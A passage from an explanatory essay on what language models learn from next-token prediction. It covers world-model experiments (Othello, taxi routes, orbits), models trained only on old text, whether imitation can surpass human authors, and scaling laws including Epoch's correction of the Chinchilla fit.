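The child's total is about 58 times the text's, in line with LeCun's claim of 50 times. He also multiplies the text figure by 0.75 words per token, which doesn't belong in a count of bytes but makes little difference. In the same notes, he correctly calculates that reading all that text would take 170,000 years at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

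The estimates used in this calculation are much less certain than the arithmetic. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later version in which all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, and a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision. The vision figure is consistent with a rate of 1 byte per second per fiber instead of 10. Changing two rough assumptions has eliminated the child's fiftyfold lead. Other estimates put the optic nerves' total capacity at about 1 to 10 megabits per second, which gives between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes over the same waking hours. The low end is about a third of the amount of text in the first version, and the high end is less than four times that amount.

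Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) calls the raw sensory rate meaningless because most of the input is extremely predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. He adds that deaf and blind people's fluid intelligence, their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal. This would be very surprising if intelligence depended on the volume of sensory data. According to Le, LeCun replies that redundancy is exactly what a system needs to learn from unlabeled data. Some redundancy is necessary, since a learner can't find patterns in data that has none. But a learner that has seen a pattern a thousand times gains little from the next thousand, so the number of bytes is still a poor measure of what it can learn.

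LeCun's comparison does point to a real puzzle, which is that children learn to speak and reason from far less language than models need. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers several explanations, including sensory data and embodiment, and finds none satisfactory. If vision doesn't explain the difference, the way people learn may explain it.

### What writers leave out

It seems more important to ask what kind of information is missing from text. People mostly write down their conclusions. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a corrected program doesn't show how its author found the bug. The instruction to knead dough until it feels right relies on the reader's sense of touch. A model trained on such documents is given the results of thinking and doing, and has to infer most of the process. Some text does record the process, such as lab notebooks and long troubleshooting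 threads on forums, but there is much less of it.

Leaving things out also makes text useful, because people have already observed the world and picked out what mattered. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced them to laws that fit in a few sentences. A model that reads those sentences needs neither the observations nor the computing power to find the pattern in them. For learning facts and theories, a gigabyte of textbooks is probably far more useful than a gigabyte of video.

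Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different abilities. People write more about what they think is worth explaining to each other than about what they do without explaining it. A model might therefore learn the contents of a field more easily than the judgment of someone who works in it. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this, and the supply is running out.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

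Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much structure a dataset contains for a learner with limited computing power. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed time limit, and choose the one with the smallest value of:

length of the program + expected surprise of the data under the program

Both terms are measured in bits. The chosen program's length is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure this learner can extract. The remaining surprise is the data's "time-bounded entropy", which looks random to the learner whether or not it is.

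For example, suppose a program of 1,000 bits leaves 900 million bits of surprise in a dataset, while a program of 10 million bits leaves 600 million. The second has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 10 million bits. Suppose a third program, 1 million bits long, leaves only 400 million bits of surprise but takes a thousand years to run. A learner with a one-year limit can't use it, so the extra 200 million bits that the third program could predict are indistinguishable from noise to that learner.

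Finzi and colleagues prove that this gap can be very large. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small secret number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A million-bit output from a 256-bit seed contains at most 256 bits of information in Shannon's sense. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, a learner whose running time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the data will find nearly a million bits of randomness in that output and almost no structure. Text can therefore contain information that no real predictor can use.

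Limited computing power can also give a learner more structure to find. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by running the rules, but a limited observer does better by learning the larger patterns that emerge, such as the shapes that glide across the grid. These patterns take more bits to describe than the rules do. A predictor trained on text may therefore not be restricted to learning what the writers put into it, because a limited learner may need concepts that appear nowhere in the process that produced the data.

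Epiplexity is also better than byte count for comparing text with images. Randomly shuffled pixels take up as many bytes as a photograph, but a model can learn almost nothing from them. Finzi and colleagues argue that measurements of epiplexity help explain why pretraining on text transfers to more tasks than pretraining on images. They warn, however, that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure will help with a particular task. The definition also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best program within the time limit.

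### Othello boards

Only experiments can show what models learn in real training. The best-known one uses the board game Othello. Each move places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so one move can change much of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li and colleagues, describes Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict the next move in lists of moves. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model has 25 million parameters and more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

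The model could in theory do this by memorizing sequences, so the researchers also tested it on games they had kept out of training. These included every game that starts with a particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The model still predicted legal moves.

Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to infer the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and found that the activity represented the board. Probes alone can't show that the model uses this information, so the researchers also edited the activity to represent a different board. The model's predictions changed to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, found that the encoding was simpler than it had first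 appeared. The model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, and adding or subtracting the right vectors is enough to change the board it represents. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuan and Søgaard, repeated the work with seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' internal features to the board without labeled examples.

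These results rule out the claim that a predictor trained only on form must be limited to surface statistics. They don't show that a predictor trained on human text will also learn more than that. The moves in an Othello game determine the board completely, every training game was legal, and there is little else to learn. Human text leaves out most of the state of the world, its writers are sometimes wrong, and it contains many easier patterns to learn first.

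### Streets and orbits

In two later experiments, models predicted well without learning a coherent picture of the world. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list of the start, the destination and the turns in between, and the models learned to predict the next turn. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, keeping the real intersections and adding a nonexistent street only when a route could not be explained otherwise. The map still included streets whose directions are physically impossible.

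To test whether a few stray errors in the model's routes had caused this, the researchers took routes from the true map and corrupted them until they contained errors at the same rate. The map they reconstructed from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned an accurate map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that a map reconstructed from a model's routes can't show whether the model has a bad map or reads a good one badly. A driver with a perfect map who is wrong about which corner they are on will also make impossible turns. By making targeted changes to the model's internal activity, the researchers found that it does contain a map and uses it to navigate. They attribute the errors to the mechanisms that locate the model on the map and guide it. If they are right,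 the model's errors have a common cause, and the random errors in the earlier comparison were a poor match for them. A passenger would get the same wrong directions either way, but a model can learn about the world without being able to use that knowledge reliably.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to predict these forces easily, but when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted this model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

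The data almost certainly contained enough information to find the law of gravitation, since Newton worked it out with the help of Kepler's description of very similar data. Extracting the law can't require unrealistic computing power either, because it is short and quick to apply. Training failed to produce it because the model could predict orbits well by learning their shapes, and nothing in its loss favored the law behind them. Force is only one way to test for understanding, and a model could know a lot about orbits without organizing that knowledge around forces. But it would still be less prepared than Newton for a situation unlike its training data.

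A model trained on human text, by contrast, can learn Newton's law from any physics textbook, so it doesn't have to discover gravitation to predict a page about it. The orbit result is therefore much stronger evidence against the hope that prediction will uncover laws no one has written down than against the claim that it can learn laws already in print.

### Models that have read only old books

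Researchers can test that hope by training a model only on text from before some date and checking whether it can work out what people discovered later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and compares it with a "modern twin" that had the same architecture and amount of training computation but was trained on web text.

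The old-text model did worse on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half, and the two models were similar on language understanding and numeracy. Some of the remaining gap may come from poorly transcribed scans. In separate tests, training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same books transcribed by people. So books and newspapers from before 1931 seem to contain most of what a model of this size needs for basic language and arithmetic.

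Levine and colleagues also tested similar old-text models on Python, a programming language created about sixty years after the cut-off. Each prompt included a few example functions, and each model got 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, which contains code, although results improved slowly with larger training runs. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required some grasp of inverse operations, but far less than general programming ability.

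Keeping later text out is difficult. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the United Nations, probably from misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. One check is to measure how well a model predicts descriptions of historical events, since its predictions should get worse for events after the cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that the predictions of several such models began to worsen around their cut-off dates. It also tested the models with direct questions about the events, since a right answer about a later event is a sign of leakage. An apparent discovery by one of these models would need much more careful checking, because a single stray encyclopedia article could explain it.

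Physics is a harder test. *GPT-1905* is a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on about 40 billion tokens from before Einstein published special relativity. A related project started with a model trained on pre-1900 text and gave it evidence of effects that 19th-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, according to its model card. But this version had also been trained further on physics texts, fine-tuned, and trained with reinforcement learning to explain exactly these contradictions, so its score can't show how much it learned just from predicting the old text.

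Levine and colleagues repeat a question asked by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They propose tests of this kind but don't report running one. If a model succeeded, and no later text had leaked into its training data, that would show that prediction can get more out of human text than its writers had yet seen in it. Failure would be much less informative. It wouldn't show that the information was missing, since Einstein worked largely from physics already in print, and a small model trained on badly scanned newspapers might fail for many other reasons.

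## Can a model trained on human text surpass its authors?

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so the best possible result would seem to be a perfect copy of people, which would be no better than they are. Patel raised this objection in his interview with Sutskever. The same puzzle arises outside text. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods for training systems on demonstrations, says it is "a common point of confusion" how a system that only mimics an expert could outperform that expert.

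Models surpassed every individual author in breadth some time ago. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. But a model could do that by copying a different person on each subject. The objection is about depth, meaning whether a model can do a single task better than the best of the people whose writing it learned from.

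### A person abler than anyone in the data

Sutskever proposed asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought a good enough network could extrapolate how that person would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said from the data of regular people. He thought a model that had learned how their thoughts lead to what they write could apply that knowledge to a combination of characteristics that nobody has. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

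A model trained on text by people of many levels of ability might learn how stronger writers differ from weaker ones and extrapolate a little past the strongest. The further it extrapolates, the less evidence its training data provides about whether it is still improving.

There is some evidence that a model can extrapolate slightly beyond the best performance in its training data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learned by prediction from recorded attempts at a task. When users prompted it for a higher score than any in its training data, it could outperform the best recorded attempt. But its training records were labeled with how well each attempt went, and ordinary text rarely comes with a measure of its author's ability.

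*How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, mainly objects that text reflects people's ideas about the world and not the world itself. It also objects that people contradict one another, so there is no single view to extrapolate from. This seems a minor problem, since a good predictor has to distinguish astronomers from flat-earthers anyway. The main objection is more serious, because if everyone in the data shares a mistake, an imaginary person built from their characteristics will probably share it too.

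### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone with a calculator can write the line "55,409,243; 6,997; 7,919" by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A predictor reads from left to right, so it sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still write the line instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to predict the primes from the product.

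Less artificial text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper may report an experiment that took years, and the predictor has to estimate the outcome without running the experiment. Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days on some passages, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers to compute each prediction.

These examples show that the training objective keeps favoring improvement beyond human ability, but not that training will produce it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large products, and commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that no realistic network or amount of text would come close to perfect prediction. Lines like these are also too rare to affect the average loss much, as with the wrong pronoun in Gwern's example, so training puts little pressure on the model to predict them better.

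Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPT training task is harder than being a human. One commenter replied that human brains face an equally open-ended task, because they predict their sensory input and nobody does this perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that his claim would be false if it compared the two tasks at their hardest. He said he had meant only to rebut the argument that imitating people can't require abilities people lack, and his rebuttal seems right.

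### The arithmetic of a vote

A group can also be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five such experts it is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula and notes that accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, provided each voter is independently right more than half the time.

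The vote is more accurate than a single expert only because the experts' errors are independent. If the three experts learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as each expert alone. In real groups, errors are somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose that all experts share a misconception on 20% of questions, and that on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall, but a vote of three is now right only 76.6% of the time, and adding more experts can't raise that above 80%.

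### Chess players rated 1000

A language model's probabilities reflect how often the people who wrote its training text would write each continuation. Whether the model benefits from their combined judgment depends on how the software samples from those probabilities.

Suppose a chess position has one good move and two bad ones. Player A chooses the good move 40% of the time and the first bad move 60% of the time. Player B also chooses the good move 40% of the time, but otherwise chooses the second bad move. A model that has learned equally from both players assigns a probability of 40% to the good move and 30% to each bad move. If the model's moves are sampled in proportion to these probabilities, it plays the good move 40% of the time, just like the players. If the most probable move is always chosen, it plays the good move every time.

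Zhang and colleagues prove that the first half of this example holds generally. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question, a perfect imitator's average score equals the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's. The imitation objection is therefore correct under these assumptions.

Lowering the "temperature", a sampling setting, gets around this. At a temperature of 1, software samples in proportion to the model's probabilities, and lower temperatures favor the more probable options. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 98–2 at 0.1. Close to zero, the software almost always takes the top option, which amounts to a vote among the people in the training data.

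To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 50 million parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess. The training data included only the moves and the final result of each game, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained each model on games by players at or below a set rating, then measured its strength in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three difficulty settings.

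| Highest-rated players in the training data | Result at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Reached about 1500 |
| 1300 | Reached about 1500 |
| 1500 | Did not surpass its players |

Elsewhere the researchers put the first model at about 1450. Even a 450-point rating lead is large, since by the usual rating formula the stronger player should score about 93% of the possible points. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

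Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated dataset, but they could measure it only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Possibly, a model of this size can't play much above 1500 without seeing the board, which would have left the third model no room to surpass the players it learned from.

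Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise. A vote can only pick an answer that some of the voters already gave. But the comparison with a vote is loose for much of a chess game, because most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occurred only once in the training data, so the model had to generalize from other positions.

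### Combining what different people know

The proof against plain imitation assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each would score 60% on an exam covering both equally. If 90% of the writing in each field comes from its own expert, ordinary sampling gives the right answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. So if people mostly write about what they know, a model can outscore both its authors without lowering the temperature.

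Abreu and colleagues tested several ways a model might surpass its authors by training models on paragraphs from simulated experts. The paragraphs described fictional people and places, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. In one experiment, each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but a model trained on 100 experts' paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable output. The correct answer was usually the most common one because the experts' errors were scattered over many different answers. At a temperature of 1, where a model samples according to its probabilities, accuracy stayed close to 20%. In another experiment, experts knew as little as 1% of the facts, and a model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

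The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who composed a song, another might know where that composer was born, and the question would ask for the birthplace of the song's composer. A 1-billion-parameter model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. It had learned almost all of the individual facts, so most of its failures came from not combining them. When it could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%.

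This is the best evidence here that prediction can yield something none of the authors knew. The discovery is modest, though, because every piece was already in the text and the model had seen 80,000 examples of the same kind of combination. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which someone hoping for new physics would want.

Recent chess models suggest that learning from better players helps, but not enough to reproduce their ability. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model trained only by prediction that won 163 and lost 7 of 200 games against the *Transcendence* model trained on players rated up to 1500. The paper also describes 14 versions of a related model, each trained further on one top player's moves. Most became slightly better at predicting that player's moves, but their strength stayed within 40 rating points of the model they started from.

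*Mixture of Masters* (2026) had more success with specialization. It trained separate models on individual grandmasters' games, and each became stronger than the model it started from. A system that chose among the best five also beat an otherwise identical system whose components had trained on randomly mixed games. But the individual models scored only 58% to 66% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which any grandmaster would beat easily. They were still much weaker than the players they imitated, so they had not reached the supposed limit of imitation.

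### A typical answer and the best one

A model that can surpass its authors may still not do so when answering a question. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compares a predictor to an actress who can work out which mistakes you will make. When she plays you, she makes those mistakes, though she may make far fewer herself.

A perfect predictor would also reproduce a popular misconception. Suppose 70% of the people who answer some question online get it wrong in the same way, and the other 30% get it right. The predictor would give the wrong answer a probability of 70%, for an average loss of about 0.88 bits. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99% would have an average loss of about 4.7 bits. Training would therefore push it back toward the popular answer, even if other training text contained enough information to work out the right one. Lowering the sampling temperature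 would make the wrong answer even more likely, because it is already the most probable.

A prompt can help by setting up a context in which better answers are typical. The right answer is more likely to follow a question in a professional journal than the same question on a general forum. Sutskever's proposal extends this by having the prompt describe an author more capable than any real one. But real documents that introduce a person of unmatched insight are often novels or advertisements, so a good predictor would often continue the prompt as fiction or advertising.

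In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, imagines releasing a language model in a world where people believed the Earth was flat. He says the model would keep describing the Earth as flat unless it could interact with the real world. Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience.

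Silver may underestimate what that world's text would contain. Its ships' logs would record sailing times that fit a globe better than a flat map, so a model could in principle lower its loss by representing the Earth as round. The experiment with planetary orbits is a reason to doubt that training would find this representation. Even if it did, the model would still answer that the Earth was flat, because that is what the people of that world would have written. Getting the correct answer would take a prompt that made it likely, or further training, such as reinforcement learning, that rewarded correct answers.

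## How far does prediction alone get, and what does each gain cost?

A network predicts better when developers give it more weights, more text and more computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much better. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as each resource grew, provided the other resources weren't holding the model back:

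- Limited by parameters, N: loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Limited by training tokens, D: loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Limited by computation, C: loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The loss is in nats per token, and C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. Curves of this form are called power laws. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so they have no fundamental meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls, and all three are small.

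The third formula assumes that developers split their computation between model size and text in the best way. Multiplying the loss by r then takes r^(−1/0.05) = r^(−20) times as much computation.

| Reduction in loss | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times as much |
| 10% | 8 times as much |
| 25% | 300 times as much |
| 50% | 1 million times as much |

These results supported the trainability claim in one respect, because the network's shape hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues changed its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss moved by only a few percent. Developers could make progress just by spending more, but each further percentage cut in the loss would multiply the amount they had to spend.

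### A floor under the curve

A power law like this can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss below the irreducible loss.

Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas for predicting loss eventually contradict each other. Their recipe uses most of any extra computation to train larger models and increases the amount of text slowly. At some point, the loss predicted from computation falls below the lowest loss that the token formula gives for that much text. They estimated that this happens at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, although the values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

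Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that a network with only N parameters would have even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training it on only D tokens, in a limited number of steps. The other letters are constants fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs.

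Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues on how to use additional computation. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally lower it toward the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

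To test the new advice, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

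### Epoch's correction

The constants in the 2022 formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organization Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

- Original: loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28
- Corrected: loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

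The original paper's margins of error were suspiciously narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding the exponents in the published version made the fit even worse. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the problem with the program.

Chinchilla's recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters still holds, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated it in two other ways. Their faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one implies about 20, which agrees with the other two estimates.

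Putting both models into the corrected formula shows why Chinchilla did better:

| Model | Irreducible loss | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

By this formula, Chinchilla's loss was 0.157 nats above the floor, so more computation could have lowered its total loss by at most 8%. Halving the excess would take about 49 times as much computation and lower the total by 4%. The original constants gave an excess of 0.23 nats, almost 50% more.

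The floor is only an estimate, with a standard error of 0.03 nats, about a fifth of Chinchilla's excess loss. It is also extrapolated from one kind of network trained on one mixture of text, so it estimates the loss that would remain if developers kept scaling up that kind of network and the same mixture of text indefinitely. A different design, such as one that makes better use of distant context, might reach a lower loss.

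### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

Gwern's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* relied partly on the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He gave GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and GPT-3's as about 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats.

He calculated 3.3 bits from a perplexity of about 10 (log₂(10) = 3.32). The 1.73 came from a formula fitted to the GPT-3 models. It must be in nats, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which is in nats, gives 1.76 for the same amount of computation. Since 1.73 nats is 2.50 bits, the loss fell from 3.32 to 2.50 bits, or about 25%. This comparison is approximate because the two losses were for different collections of text.

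The correction greatly reduces the implied amount of computation. By the 2020 formula, halving the loss would have taken a million times as much computation, whereas a 25% cut takes about 300 times as much. The correction also means that GPT-3's new abilities came with a much smaller fall in loss than Gwern thought, which supports his claim that small reductions matter.

Gwern's forecast looks weaker when the loss is read in nats. He projected that a thousand times more computation would lower the loss to about 1.24, if the curve continued that far. That is well below the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had suggested as a possible floor. GPT-3's loss of 2.50 bits per token is also about 0.58 bits per character, using their figure of 4.3 characters per token for similar web text. GPT-3 was therefore already below the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern proposed as human level, which is another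 reason to doubt that average loss can identify human-level ability.

### Rare skills come last

To explain why loss would follow a power law, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a procedure for adding numbers, and a network has either learned it or not. Some quanta help with predictions much more often than others. Since training lowers average loss, a network should learn them in order of how often they help.

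Suppose the quantum in position k on that list helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, then after learning the first n:

loss above the floor ∝ 1/n^α

A network with twice as many parameters has room for about twice as many quanta, so its loss falls as a power law in size with exponent α. Loss falls more slowly with the amount of training text. If learning each quantum takes a fixed number of examples, rarer quanta require more text to supply them, and the exponent drops to α/(α+1).

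Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a series of open models. At that value, the 1,000th quantum on the list would help about 1,800 times less often than the first, and a network that doubled the number of quanta it had learned would lower its removable loss by only about 6%. A network could therefore learn thousands of new skills with almost no visible change in its average loss.

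If this is right, when a model learns a skill depends mainly on how often the skill helps predict text, and much less on how difficult the skill is or how much it matters to the user. Checking a long derivation for a subtle mistake may be very useful to an engineer, but it helps predict very few of the tokens on the internet. Michaud and colleagues note that one could in principle forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help with prediction.

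They first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss still fell smoothly. For real text, they grouped 10,000 tokens by the weights a small Pythia model seemed to use to predict them. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24, compared with the 1.08 their theory predicted, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result supports the theory only weakly.

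The quanta model's riskiest assumption, as its developers say, is that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces, or quanta. Performance on most real tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. This could be because most tokens depend on many quanta, but learning might simply be continuous. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from a different model of data and suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the effect of size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The general prediction that rare skills are learned late doesn't depend on the pieces being separate, and it seems much safer than the rest of the theory.

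### What a lower loss says about ability

A fall of 0.01 nats in average loss could come from slightly better predictions everywhere, or from one token in 500 whose probability rose from 0.6% to 90%. The model has clearly learned to do something new only in the second case.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about a model's task performance is lost by looking only at its average loss. The usual way to forecast a model's score on a task is to fit an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy. They gave this method an advantage by supplying the true average loss at the later point in training. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. They then trained a small neural network to make forecasts from the model's earlier scores and its probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. This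 network's forecasts were off by 1.99 points, though it was given data from only the first 20% of each training run.

They also tried a version that received the earlier scores and only the average probability, and another that received the scores alone. The version with scores alone did better on 8 of the 10 main benchmarks, so adding the average often made the forecasts worse.

Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse, so it is hard to fit one curve to them all. But the models in these tests had at most 12 billion parameters, and errors of two to four points are not enormous. The result mainly shows that a developer can't predict specific abilities from the loss, even when the loss itself is perfectly predictable.

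Scores averaged over many tasks track text prediction more closely. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks. All were base models, so post-training didn't contribute to their scores. The paper also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text it was unlikely to have seen: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, meaning that models that compressed the text better scored higher. The relationship was nearly linear even though the models came from different organizations and had different designs.

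These findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues matched the text to the ability and compared finished models that were far apart in quality, while Hu and colleagues used general web text to forecast single tasks during training. A straight line through many models also doesn't prove that lower loss caused the higher scores, since developers with more resources tend to improve everything at once. The relationship may not be linear, either. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a logarithmic relationship for code. On that pattern, equal percentage cuts in bits per character bring equal gains in score, so a fixed cut of 0.01 bits raises the score more for a model that is already good.

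### What base models achieve

GPT-3 is still the clearest historical example of a model gaining abilities from prediction alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested the 175-billion-parameter base model using only prompts. On some tasks, the model was competitive with the best systems fine-tuned for those tasks. People had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. GPT-3 still performed poorly on several of the test sets.

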